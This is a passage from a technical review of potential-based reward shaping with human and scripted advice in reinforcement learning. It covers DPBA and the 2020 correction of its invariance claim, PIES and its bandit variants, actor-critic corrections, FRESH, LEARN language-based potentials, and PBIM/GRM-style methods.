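where E is the average over possible next states and actions. The second term averages to zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe it as encouraging transitions that turn out better than expected. But Φ adds up negated advice, so a higher potential means that less praise lies ahead, and the term in fact favours such transitions. For example, the move from S to M normally earns 1. If the agent then chooses to go back, which leads to more praise in total than leaving, that same move earns only 0.81.

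### Two learning speeds and a claim of invariance

The potential depends on the agent's policy, because a′ is the action the agent actually chooses next. When the Q-values change, the policy changes too, and so does the potential that Φ should converge to. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore learn the potential faster than the Q-values. Their convergence argument requires α/β to approach zero, so that the policy changes ever more slowly relative to the potential and is almost fixed while Φ is learned. They name the theorem they would use but omit the detailed proof.

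Their experiments may not have come close to meeting this condition. In the grid task, β stayed at 0.1, while α started at 0.05 and was repeatedly multiplied by 0.999. If α shrank at every step, learning would have almost stopped within one episode of 10,000 steps. More likely, it shrank once per episode. It would then still have been at about 90% of its starting value after 100 episodes, and the potential would have learned only about twice as fast as the Q-values throughout.

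Harutyunyan and colleagues did not think that policy invariance depended on any of this. They argued that Φ has to converge for the shaping reward to match the advice, but that the dynamic form keeps the optimal policy safe either way. Their argument adds up the discounted shaping rewards from the first state and action. All the later potentials cancel, leaving

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ₀(s, a),

where Q′ is the Q-value in the shaped task and Φ₀ is the initial potential. As with look-ahead advice, the agent can recover the best action by adding the potential back, and here they took the initial potential to be the one to add. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, there is nothing to add, and the agent can simply choose the action with the largest Q′.

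This made DPBA look convenient, because a designer could take any advice reward, start a second table at zero and leave the rule for choosing actions unchanged. But the argument contains an error, which was discovered in 2020.

### The grid and the pole

The first experiment gave DPBA an advice reward for moving right or down, the same bonus that had trapped an agent in a loop on the 20 × 20 grid. Over the same 100 episodes per run, the DPBA agent did not get trapped and learned to reach the goal significantly faster than an agent without advice.

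The potential had probably not converged by then. The agent would receive the full advice for the first moves of the route only once their potentials had fallen to about −33. With a β of 0.1, they fall by roughly 0.1 per visit at first, so this would take hundreds of visits. For much of the experiment, the shaping reward was therefore probably well below the bonus that had caused the loop. It would also have favoured exploration, since a praised move to a rarely visited square earns much more at this stage than one to a square as familiar as the current one. The experiment shows that DPBA can speed up learning, but it is weaker evidence that the method prevents loops once the agent receives the full advice.

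Harutyunyan and colleagues left out of the comparison a simpler potential, the sum of the agent's two coordinates, because it requires knowledge about states and the experiment was about advice on actions. They note that this potential does better early on because the program does not have to learn it.

The second experiment used the pole-balancing task, again with a reward of 0.1 for each push towards the lean. It compared five agents over 50 runs of 100 episodes. Instead of action advice, one agent received a state potential that fell with the square of the pole's angle. The table gives the average number of steps each agent kept the pole up, out of a possible 10,000. "Final" refers to the last tenth of training.

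| Agent | Best γ | Final, best γ | Overall, best γ | Final, γ = 0.8 | Overall, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.8 | 5,115 | 3,122 | 5,115 | 3,122 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,821 | 6,357 | 3,405 |
| Advice used as the potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 3,963 | 80 | 66 |
| Angle potential | 0.99 | 9,860 | 8,292 | 3,745 | 2,118 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,982 | 9,181 | 8,662 | 5,228 |

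DPBA had the best result in every column. With its best discount factor, it balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes. Its lead over the angle potential was small by the end of training but larger over the whole run, so its main advantage was that it learned faster.

Direct advice also did well here, since looping for praise does little harm in this task. Direct advice still distorts the task slightly. Keeping the pole perfectly upright earns no advice reward because the pole leans to neither side, so the agent earns more reward by letting it lean.

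The results depend heavily on the discount factor γ. DPBA's overall average fell by more than 40% when γ rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that the Q-values and the potential share γ in their method. A low γ makes the potential easier to learn. If every action earned advice of 0.1, the potential would have to reach about −0.17 at γ = 0.4, −0.5 at γ = 0.8 and −10 at γ = 0.99. A low γ also makes the agent short-sighted, but they argue that this matters less when the shaping reward gives it immediate guidance.

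At γ = 0.4, a fall five steps away counts for about 1% of its penalty. The agent was therefore learning almost entirely from the advice, much as a TAMER agent learns from predicted approval. It succeeded because pushing in the direction the pole leans is a good way to balance it. The best DPBA result is thus stronger evidence that this rule is useful than that the method combines advice well with a distant environment reward. The results at γ = 0.8 are better evidence of how well it does that, and DPBA still had a clear lead there. Harutyunyan and colleagues reported no DPBA result at γ = 0.99, where the other shaped agents did best. They suggested giving the potential its own discount factor but did not test this.

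The advice in both experiments came from a formula and was always consistent and helpful. Live human advice, which may be inconsistent, was left for later work.

### People advising Mario

*Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) tested DPBA live on a public version of the game Super Mario Bros. The agent chose among 12 combinations of controller buttons 25 times a second. It earned points for killing enemies and collecting coins, and lost points for getting hurt or dying. It estimated Q-values from 84,864 features, which described what Mario could do at that moment and where the nearest enemies were.

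People watched the first five episodes at full speed and pressed a key whenever they thought Mario had done something good. The agent then played 95 more episodes alone. One group of advisers were experts who knew how the program represented the game. The others did not, and some of them had never played Mario. Each condition had 21 runs.

Advisers pressed the key on about 1.5% of the agent's decisions, or about 45 times per trial. This implies that the advice phase lasted about 3,000 decisions, or only about two minutes of play. The table gives the average points, with standard errors.

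| Points | No adviser | Non-expert adviser | Expert adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice phase | −376 ± 51 | 401 ± 54 | 402 ± 62 |
| Cumulative | 470 ± 83 | 677 ± 60 | 774 ± 47 |

During the advice phase, both advised groups scored nearly 800 points more than the agent without advice. The difference between experts and non-experts was not significant in either row. Harutyunyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates advice of varying quality, but both groups were trying to help, so the result does not show how the agent would perform with bad advice.

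The benefit seems to have outlasted the advice. The cumulative scores are probably averages per episode over all 100 episodes. If so, the first five episodes account for only about 39 points of the cumulative gain, which was 207 points for non-experts and 304 for experts, and the rest came after people had stopped pressing the key. The evidence is stronger for experts, since the non-experts' cumulative gain is only about twice its standard error.

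The experiment did not try to match each press to the action that had prompted it. Knox and Stone had assumed a reaction time of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which is 5 to 15 decisions at Mario's speed, so a press usually arrived several decisions late. Eligibility traces passed some of the credit back to earlier decisions, and Harutyunyan and colleagues treated the remaining error as noise. The error may have done little harm because Mario often repeats the same action many times in a row. It would matter more if a wrong action immediately followed the right one.

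Feedback was also purely positive. Pressing the key gave a fixed advice reward, and silence gave zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues based this choice on a teaching style described in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues). In two online studies, people taught a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 125 of 227 training sessions, people usually rewarded correct actions and gave no response to incorrect ones. In another 93 sessions, they responded to both. Many participants came from dog-training forums, where withholding a treat is a familiar way to show disapproval, so the first style may be less common among other people.

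When a teacher uses this style, silence means the action was wrong. Loftin and colleagues built a learning program that used each teacher's feedback to infer what their silence meant. It learned the whole task correctly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a program built on the assumption that teachers usually respond to both right and wrong actions.

Silence is much harder to interpret in Mario. The dog faced a new rat every two seconds, which gave the person time to respond to each action, but Mario makes 25 decisions a second, too many for anyone to judge individually. About 98.5% of Mario's decisions received no press, and most of those can't have been mistakes. DPBA still treats each one as an advice reward of zero and learns from it, but TAMER doesn't update its model when the person is silent.

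As a result, DPBA gradually forgets praise that the person does not repeat. Suppose an action has a potential of −1 because of earlier praise, β is 0.1, and the potential of whatever follows it is zero. After ten more visits without a press, the potential shrinks to −0.35, and the shaping reward for the action falls from 1 to 0.35. Forgetting is useful if the person has changed their mind or the advice was wrong. But people also stop praising an action once they think the agent has learned it, as Cobot's users did, and the program receives the same zeros in both cases.

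## The flaw in learned advice potentials and its repairs, 2020 to 2023

In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that DPBA was policy invariant because all the potentials except the initial one, Φ₀, cancel when the shaping rewards are summed from the first step of training. In 2020, Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this result holds only for the first state and action the agent ever visits.

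### The potential at the time of the choice

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s at time t, well into training. The shaping rewards from that moment on are

[γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(s, a)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)] + …

The terms cancel in pairs as before. If the potentials are bounded and any final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φₜ(s, a), so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

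The offset is the current potential, Φₜ, which has by this time learned from a great deal of advice. Starting Φ at zero therefore doesn't preserve the optimal policy. To recover the best action for the task, the agent has to pick the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a), as in look-ahead advice. Behboudian and colleagues call this version corrected DPBA.

The 2015 sum is correct as a total from the first step of training. But an agent in its fiftieth episode chooses actions based on the rewards that follow that point. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps into training contributes less than 0.00003 of its value to the 2015 total, so that total hardly depends on the rewards that matter for later choices.

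Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem does not have this problem, because their potentials depend only on the state. The current offset Φₜ(s) lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, so their order does not change. The difference between Φ₀ and Φₜ matters only when the potential also depends on the action, as it must to encode advice about actions.

### The task plus the advice

The same conclusion follows from DPBA's purpose, without working through a sum. The method adjusts Φ until the shaping reward equals the advice reward R† on average. An agent that receives R† on top of the environment reward learns to maximise the two together, whether the designer adds R† directly or a learned potential reproduces it.

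Write Q† for the expected discounted total of advice that follows an action. DPBA learns its potential from −R†, so the potential settles at −Q†, and

Q′ = Q − Φ = Q + Q†.

Adding Φ back when choosing gives Q + Q† − Q† = Q. The correction restores the original task by subtracting the advice again.

The path with squares S and M and a door shows the effect. The person gives +1 for moving from S to M, −0.5 for moving back and +1 for leaving, the door has an environment reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. For an agent that normally leaves, the values at M are:

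| Action at M | Q | Φ | Q′ = Q − Φ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by the door | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Go back to S | 0.81 | −1.21 | 2.02 | 0.81 |

A DPBA agent picks the action with the largest Q′, so it goes back, while the corrected agent leaves. Once the DPBA agent goes back regularly, going back is worth 2.11 and leaving is still worth 2, so it stays in the loop. The person's signals cause the same loop when the designer adds them directly. DPBA only delays it until the agent has learned the potential.

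### What the 2015 tests could not show

The 2015 experiments used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether DPBA could lead an agent to a worse policy, so nobody noticed the flaw. The pole-balancing task was unlikely to reveal it, because even advice added directly does little harm there.

On the 20 × 20 grid, the same advice trapped the agent when the designer added it directly. By the argument above, a DPBA agent should eventually loop too, because the reward of 1 at the goal is too small to prevent it, but the runs were probably too short for the potential to reach its final values. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the task with the same settings and again found that DPBA learned faster than plain Sarsa, but these good early results don't rule out a bad final policy.

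To expose the flaw, they built a much smaller task, a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, no other environment reward and a limit of 100 steps per episode. The adviser was a fixed rule that gave +1 for every move away from the goal. Such advice should slow learning, but under a policy-invariant method the agent should still eventually find the best route.

They set γ to 0.3, so the agent gives little weight to later rewards. In Knox and Stone's experiments, low discount factors had prevented most loops, but here the harmful bonus is immediate and as large as the reward at the goal. From a square next to the goal, entering the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping away earns 1 from the adviser, and the agent can still return and enter the goal two steps later, which adds 0.3² = 0.09. Stepping away is therefore better when the advice is added to the task reward.

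Over 50 runs, DPBA settled on a worse policy than plain Sarsa. The agents' rate of random actions started at 10% and fell to zero. Starting at 30% or 50% did not help, so too little exploration was not the cause. The corrected version learned the optimal policy despite the bad advice.

### Why good advice slowed the corrected agent

Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice, giving +1 for every move towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the best route, but it took longer than an agent with no advice.

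They explain that the agent adds back the latest potential, while its Q-values come from rewards based on earlier ones. Praise makes the potential more negative over time, so the amount added back is too negative and biases the agent against the praised action.

The update rules show this directly. Write Q̃ = Q′ + Φ for the score by which the corrected agent chooses. In a table of values, one step changes the score of the action just taken by

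α[r + γQ̃(s′, a′) − Q̃(s, a)] + β[−R† + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

unless the agent immediately repeats the same action in the same state. The first part is the ordinary Sarsa update without any advice. The second is the change in the potential. When Φ is still zero, β is 0.1 and the adviser gives +1, the second part is −0.1. The agent's preference for an action falls because someone praised it. As Φ approaches its final values, the second part averages out to zero and the agent learns like plain Sarsa. So good advice does harm at first and has no effect later.

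The potentials recorded during the experiment fit this account. For the move into the goal, Φ was −0.29 after 10 episodes and −0.84 after 20, and it settled near −1. For the first move of the route, Φ was only −0.37 after 20 episodes and −0.92 after 50. The corrected agent began to find the best route at about episode 50, when Φ was changing little.

Fixed look-ahead advice works like helpful initial Q-values. Corrected DPBA starts with a potential of zero, which gives the agent no initial preference, and later changes to the potential push the agent in the wrong direction.

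The best learning rates also suggest that the corrected agent did better with less advice. With good advice, the best rates in the small grid were α = 0.2 for the Q-values and β = 0.1 for the potential. In the large grid, they were α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The Q-values therefore learned faster than the potential in both grids, although the 2015 convergence argument requires the opposite. In the pole-balancing task, however, β was five times α.

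The algebra also suggests a simple alternative, which Behboudian and colleagues did not test. If the program learned Φ from +R† instead of −R† and still added it back, each piece of praise would at first raise the score of the praised action. Experience would then overwrite the increase, and the optimal policy should stay the same. This would be look-ahead advice with a changing potential. The shaping reward would equal −R† on average, so the designer would have to give up the original aim of giving the agent the advice reward.

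### When the person stops advising

These experiments used rules as advisers, so the advice never stopped as it would with a person. The update rule implies what should happen after advice stops, but none of the experiments tested this.

If the program keeps updating Φ after the last button press, each update uses an advice reward of zero, so Φ can settle only at zero everywhere. The offset in Q′ shrinks with Φ, so even an uncorrected DPBA agent should return to the task's optimal policy, provided it keeps trying every action. The shaping reward does not vanish at once, because the effect of earlier praise on Φ fades gradually.

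In the door example, looping is better than leaving only while the advice keeps more than about 90% of its full strength. If the potentials fade at similar rates, the agent should start leaving soon after the person stops advising.

As with fixed look-ahead advice, criticism can affect the agent for much longer than praise, because the agent rarely tries the criticised actions. If the program freezes Φ when the person leaves, the bias never fades, because the frozen potential keeps producing the advice reward. But since the potential no longer changes, the agent can add it back without the problem that slowed corrected DPBA.

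This deduction makes the flaw less worrying for the Mario experiment, because Harutyunyan and colleagues had people advise the agent for only the first five of 100 episodes. A person who kept praising the agent throughout training would create the same problem as the scripted adviser did on the small grid.

### Advice that fades: PIES

Behboudian and colleagues set three goals for a shaping method: accept any advice reward, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. They accept that bad advice may slow early learning. Because DPBA fails the second goal and corrected DPBA fails the third, they proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which does not change the reward.

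A PIES agent keeps the same two tables as a DPBA agent. It learns Q from the environment reward only, and Φ from the negated advice. When it acts greedily, it takes the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where ξ is a weight that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C = 100, the advice has half its original weight after 50 episodes and none after 100.

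Since −Φ estimates Q†, the agent in effect chooses actions by Q + ξQ†. At ξ = 1, it combines task and advice as DPBA eventually does. At ξ = 0, it is a plain Sarsa agent, and the usual conditions for convergence apply, as they do with action biasing.

PIES therefore no longer gets policy invariance from the potential-based form. Φ is still called a potential, but no shaping reward contains it. Any bounded bias would be equally safe once its weight reached zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reserves the term "reward shaping" for methods that add something to the task reward, which excludes PIES. It lists DPBA among the shaping methods with no guarantee that still holds.

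Behboudian and colleagues first tested PIES on the 2 × 2 grid. With the bad adviser, the agent found the optimal policy and did best at C = 5, the smallest of the four values tested. Even at C = 50, it recovered soon after the bias was gone. With the good adviser, the agent did best at C = 50 and learned somewhat faster than plain Sarsa, which already needed only a few episodes.

They then tried three larger tasks, each with good advice:

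| Task | Runs | Values of C tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 grid | 50 | 50 to 300 (best 100) | Faster than plain Sarsa and corrected DPBA |
| Pole balancing, up to 200 steps | 30 | 50 to 300 (best 200) | Faster than plain Sarsa and corrected DPBA |
| Mountain car | 20 | 200 to 500 | Faster than plain Sarsa and corrected DPBA |

These comparisons did not include the original DPBA, so they don't show how much speed a designer gives up by choosing PIES. The evidence that PIES recovers from bad advice comes only from the smallest task.

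C is hard to choose in practice because it should be small for bad advice and large for good advice, and a designer usually doesn't know in advance how good the advice will be. The researchers tried several values and reported the best, as Knox and Stone had in 2010.

With live advisers, the schedule also has the same two weaknesses as Knox and Stone's first schedule. A looping agent keeps its bias until the episode ends, and a person who starts teaching late has little or no influence. Knox and Stone's 2012 traces handled both problems.

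PIES closely resembles action biasing, which was among the best methods in Knox and Stone's experiments. Action biasing adds Ĥ, the predicted approval for the next action alone, whereas PIES uses the discounted total of all future advice. Behboudian and colleagues consider PIES more general because the agent takes into account the long-term consequences of following the advice.

For advice from people, this generality may be a disadvantage. In the door example, an agent using action biasing compares +1 for leaving with −0.5 for going back, so the bias favours the door at any weight. A PIES agent that has learned Φ accurately loops until ξ falls below about 0.9. Totalling future praise created loops in the experiments of 2012 to 2019, and PIES also totals it while ξ is high. PIES has an advantage when the adviser rewards only a distant milestone, since Q† can then favour the earlier moves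 that lead there and Ĥ can't. Behboudian and colleagues did not compare the two methods experimentally, and all their advisers were scripted rules, without human hesitation, fatigue or changes of mind.

### Learning how far to trust an adviser

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed schedule with a decision the agent makes from experience. They treat this decision as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. Before each episode, the agent chooses whether to follow the Q-values it has learned from the task or the advice values in Φ, which are now learned from the advice reward with its ordinary sign. The payout is the total environment reward from that episode.

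Standard bandit algorithms assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but here it changes because the agent is still learning. Suppose an adviser leads the agent to a mediocre result straight away. The agent's own policy does worse at first, so an algorithm that mostly repeats whichever option has given more reward will keep following the adviser. The agent's own policy then gets too little practice to overtake the adviser.

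Satsangi and Behboudian proposed three algorithms that allow for improvement:

| Method | How it chooses | When it drops the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy PIES (LPIES) | Each option with equal probability | When the adviser's average past return falls below that of the agent's own policy |
| Racing PIES (RPIES) | Each option with equal probability | When even an optimistic forecast for the adviser is below a cautious one for the agent's own policy |
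| Upper-confidence-bound PIES (UPIES) | The option with the higher optimistic forecast | Never permanently |

LPIES and RPIES never drop the agent's own policy, and the claim that they are policy invariant is based on this. The support for UPIES is experimental.

The rule in LPIES can be slow to drop an adviser because its averages include the agent's early failures. Suppose the adviser's policy always earns 80, while the agent's own policy improves steadily from 0 to 100 over its first 100 episodes and then stays there. The agent's policy overtakes the adviser's after 80 of its own episodes, but its average reaches 80 only after 250. Since the agent splits its episodes evenly between the two policies, it keeps the adviser for about 500 episodes. The rule can also drop an adviser too quickly because it has no margin for chance. Satsangi and Behboudian acknowledge that a run of bad luck may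 eliminate a good adviser.

RPIES and UPIES instead forecast each option's future returns. They assume that an option's expected return never falls as the agent uses it more, and that using one option does not affect the other. If both assumptions hold, the best plan for the remaining episodes is to stay with a single option. To choose it, they fit a small neural network to each option's past returns and extend the curve over the remaining episodes. The network's weights cannot be negative, so its forecast cannot fall. They then add a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the option is used more.

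The second assumption conflicts with the reason for following advice. Episodes spent with the adviser are supposed to give the agent better experience and so improve its own policy, which means using one option should affect the other. The program also treats successive forecasts as independent, even though they rely on mostly the same data. Satsangi and Behboudian call the assumptions strong and say the treatment of uncertainty needs work.

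RPIES needs especially many episodes to reject an adviser who is almost as good as the optimal policy. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence for each bound, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 3,000 episodes per option. Until then, the agent follows the slightly worse policy half the time.

The first experiment used two artificial options and no learning agent. One option gave a constant average reward of 0.5. The other's reward began at 0 and rose by 0.01 with each use, up to a limit of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95. Over 1,000 choices, UPIES identified the better option in all four cases. A standard algorithm, which usually chose the option that had given more reward so far, stayed with the constant one even when the other would have become better.

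In the second, an agent on a 20 × 20 grid received 100 for reaching the far corner and lost 0.1 per step. One adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, and a hostile one rewarded moves away from it. A third meant well but led the agent to a nearer corner, which was worth only 5 and ended the episode. The standard algorithm kept following the third adviser, but UPIES found the best policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and RPIES found it more slowly. With the helpful adviser, all three new methods sped up learning. The hostile adviser briefly distracted UPIES and RPIES, while LPIES discarded its advice almost immediately.

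The last two experiments used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values. The adviser was another network already trained on the task, and the learner received a small advice reward for each action that matched the adviser's. In pole balancing, all three methods learned faster than an agent without advice, and UPIES was the fastest. The researchers tried only UPIES in the video game Pong, which the agent played from the screen image. It needed fewer episodes than the unadvised agent.

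These methods remove the need to guess C, but their assumptions would fit a live person poorly. If the person stops advising while Φ goes on learning, the advice values drift to zero and the policy based on them gets worse, which RPIES and UPIES assume can't happen. An agent that follows Φ for a whole episode also maximises the advice alone. In the door example, that policy loops until time runs out and gets no reward from the task. LPIES would soon drop the adviser, even though the person was right that leaving was better than going back.

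A single judgment of the adviser is also too coarse when the adviser understands one part of a task but not another. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest making this judgment separately for each state and action at every step, but they did not test the idea.

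## Deep agents and advice in words, 2019 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far choose an action by comparing Q-values, so a designer can correct for an action potential by adding Φ(s, a) to each Q-value when the agent chooses. Many agents built on neural networks instead use a policy-gradient method, in which a network turns the state into a probability for each action and the agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that turned out well more likely. Such an agent has no table of Q-values to add Φ to.

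### The correction in an actor-critic

In their actor-critic, Xiao and colleagues made the correction when updating the actor, not when choosing an action. After every step, the program computes the error

δ = r + F + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate of the value of state s, which the program also improves using δ. The actor makes the action it has just taken more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. To correct for look-ahead advice, the program trains the actor on δ + Φ(s, a) instead of δ, while look-back advice needs no correction.

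Substituting the look-ahead formula for F shows what the actor receives:

δ + Φ(s, a) = r + γΦ(s′, a′) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The advice about the action just taken, a, cancels out. Only the advice about the next action, a′, remains, so approval of a′ makes a more likely. An agent with a table adds Φ when it chooses an action, so it favors an approved action even on the first visit. The actor does not, because its probabilities do not contain Φ.

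The path with squares S and M and a door illustrates the difference. Suppose the advice sets Φ(M, door) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the door gives an environment reward of 1, γ = 0.9, and the critic's estimates are still 0.

| Action | Actor's signal, look-ahead | Actor's signal, look-back |
|---|---|---|
| S to M, before leaving by the door | 0.9 | 0 |
| M back to S | 0 | 0 |
| M to door | 1 | 2 |

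With look-ahead advice, "leave by the door" encourages the agent to enter M but gives it no extra reason to leave. The 0.9 is also temporary, because the critic gradually lowers its estimate for M by the average potential of the actions the agent takes there. Look-back advice immediately rewards leaving, which may help explain why it did much better than look-ahead advice in the mountain car task.

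The look-back agent also keeps its +1 for leaving, because the episode ends before the program can subtract it. Xiao and colleagues analysed tasks that never end, where this cannot happen.

Their convergence theorem is weaker than a guarantee of policy invariance. It bounds the gradient, which measures how much small changes to the actor's weights would improve the return from the original task. When training settles, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the critic's remaining error. The proof assumes that the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features and learns much faster than the actor. The theorem therefore did not cover the mountain car experiment, where the critic was a neural network.

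A gradient near zero can also mean that the agent is stuck. The car earned 100 at the flag and lost the square of its push at every step, so a car at the bottom of the valley loses a little reward by pushing gently and gains nothing. Without advice, it usually ended up there. Advice can therefore permanently change which policy this kind of learner settles on, even if it leaves the best policy unchanged.

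Xiao and colleagues wrote the potentials themselves before training. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) extended the method to teams of agents, with potentials that can depend on every agent's action. The designer again specifies the advice once, before training. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with methods that need a human operator, whose availability may limit where those methods can be used.

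### Labels from a person watching replays

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used feedback from a human operator to train an agent that learned the Atari games Bowling and Skiing from screen images. The operator watched recordings of the agent's play, in slow motion if necessary, and marked actions and states as good or bad. The operator could also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording.

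A neural network with 20 output branches learned from these labels. Ten branches predicted the best action in a state, and ten predicted whether a state was good. The program then trained a deep Q-network on

r + 0.2rₐ + 0.1rₛ,

where r is the game's reward. The bonus rₐ is 1 if the agent took the predicted best action, and rₛ is 1 if it arrived in a state predicted to be good. Each bonus is 0 otherwise, or if the branches disagree too much.

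This reward is not potential-based, because the agent earns another 0.1 every time it returns to a good state and the program never subtracts any bonus. Operators gave about five "bad" labels for every "good" one, unlike the TAMER trainers, who mostly praised. But a "bad" label only trains the network and never produces a negative reward, so no loop can lose bonus reward. The designers also capped each of the game's own rewards at 1, as is usual for Atari agents, so four steps with both bonuses are worth more than any single game reward.

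Xiao and colleagues warn that the agent may fall into such cycles early in training, when it has little varied feedback. They added a penalty for steps on which the screen barely changed. The penalty discourages standing still, but not looping through scenes that look different. They acknowledge that potential-based shaping would solve the problem and suggest converting the network's output to that form in future work.

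The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling over five runs, 21.4% more than a human expert, and matched the expert's score of −4,400 in Skiing. In Bowling, Double DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, scored 70.5, and Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that ignores the game's reward, scored about 180. Human feedback alone could therefore account for most of the improvement over Double DQN.

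In Bowling, labels on actions alone worked almost as well as labels on both actions and states, while labels on states alone failed to produce a high score. The comparison is not quite even, because the state bonus had half the weight of the action bonus. The easiest way to make the method potential-based would be to use the predicted probability that a state is good as Φ(s), which needs no correction, but that would discard the action labels, which were more useful.

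### Instructions as a potential

The robot that León and colleagues trained by voice recognised a fixed list of words, each linked to a movement or a number. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) let people write whatever they liked. The experiments used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls in a series of rooms.

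They cut recordings of people playing the game into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to write an instruction for each. After removing the useless ones, they had 6,870 instructions. They then trained a network called LEARN to estimate the probability that an instruction is related to a stretch of play. Its input is the instruction and a list f of the fraction of steps on which the player took each action. It receives no images of the screen.

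During reinforcement learning, f covers all the agent's actions so far in the episode. The potential is the probability that f and the instruction are related minus the probability that they are not, so it lies between −1 and 1. The agent receives

F = γΦ(f′) − Φ(f),

where f′ includes the latest action. For "climb down the ladder", pressing "down" tended to raise the score and all the other common actions tended to lower it.

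Goyal and colleagues tested 15 tasks, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a particular place. Workers wrote three instructions for each task before training, and nobody gave feedback while the agent learned. The researchers trained the agent ten times with each instruction, for 500,000 steps. They chose the weight of the language reward for each task using the other 14, which is fairer than reporting the best weight on the task itself.

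Agents completed an average of 1,529 episodes with instructions and 903 without, an increase of 69%, although the paper gives it as 60%. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks and slower in one. The final policy was better in eight tasks and not significantly different in the other seven. The network had trouble with the word "jump", partly because players usually jump while moving left or right. The study did not test adding the network's score directly, so it does not show whether the potential-based form helped.

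*Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends LEARN by using the complete sequence of actions instead of their frequencies. It also uses a language model that interprets words in context, and reports better learning than LEARN.

### A potential that depends on past actions

The 1999 theorem covers potentials over states, but Goyal and colleagues' potential Φ depends on the agent's past actions. Their proof adds a count of each past action to the state. These counts determine the action frequencies that Φ uses, so Φ becomes an ordinary state potential. The counts don't affect the environment reward or where actions lead, so a policy that was optimal without them remains optimal.

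This potential also avoids the problem with look-ahead advice. When the agent chooses its next action, the current potential depends only on earlier actions, so it lowers the value of every available action equally and the agent does not need to add it back.

But the guarantee has two gaps in practice. First, the agent observes the screen but not the action counts. Suppose two actions lead to the same screen, but one fits the instruction better. That action earns more immediately, and the agent should lose the difference later. A critic given only the screen assigns both histories the same value, so it doesn't account for the later loss. The same problem occurs with look-back advice. The effect shrinks during an episode, because after t steps a single action can change the action frequencies by only about 1/t.

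The other gap is at the end of an episode, where neither the formula nor the proof sets the potential to zero. Forbes and colleagues' 2024 comparison of shaping methods lists this one as not covering tasks that end. An agent that reaches the goal with Φ = 1 would keep that potential as well as the reward of 1. If the language reward has a weight of 1 and γ is 0.99, the agent would prefer a route that fits the instruction perfectly to one with Φ = 0, even if the perfect fit took up to 68 more steps. Setting the final potential to zero would remove this incentive.

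### Taking praise back later

A designer can also add a person's signal to the reward as it arrives and subtract it later, without explicitly building a potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced this idea for intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards that a program generates for itself, usually for exploring. The method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), adds the signals F₀, F₁ and so on to the reward at every step before the last one in an episode. On the last step it subtracts all the earlier signals, scaled up to offset discounting, so that the discounted total of the additions and the subtraction is zero.

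Forbes and colleagues then generalised this to other repayment schedules, under the name generalized reward matching (GRM). With a delay of one step, the agent receives

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ,

which is the look-back formula with the person's signal as the potential. On the last step, the program subtracts the previous signal but pays no new one, which fixes the problem of the unreturned +1 at the door.

The table shows these methods applied to the person's signals in the door example, for an agent that makes one lap before it leaves, with γ = 0.9. The last column shows ADOPS, a 2025 method, for an agent that normally leaves and has accurate value estimates.

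| Move | Person's signal | PBIM | GRM, one-step delay | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| M to S | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.61 | just below −0.52 |
| S to M | +1 | +1 | +1.56 | +1 |
| M to door | +1 | −1.87 | −1.11 | +1 |
| Discounted total | 2.09 | 0 | 0 | 2.07 |

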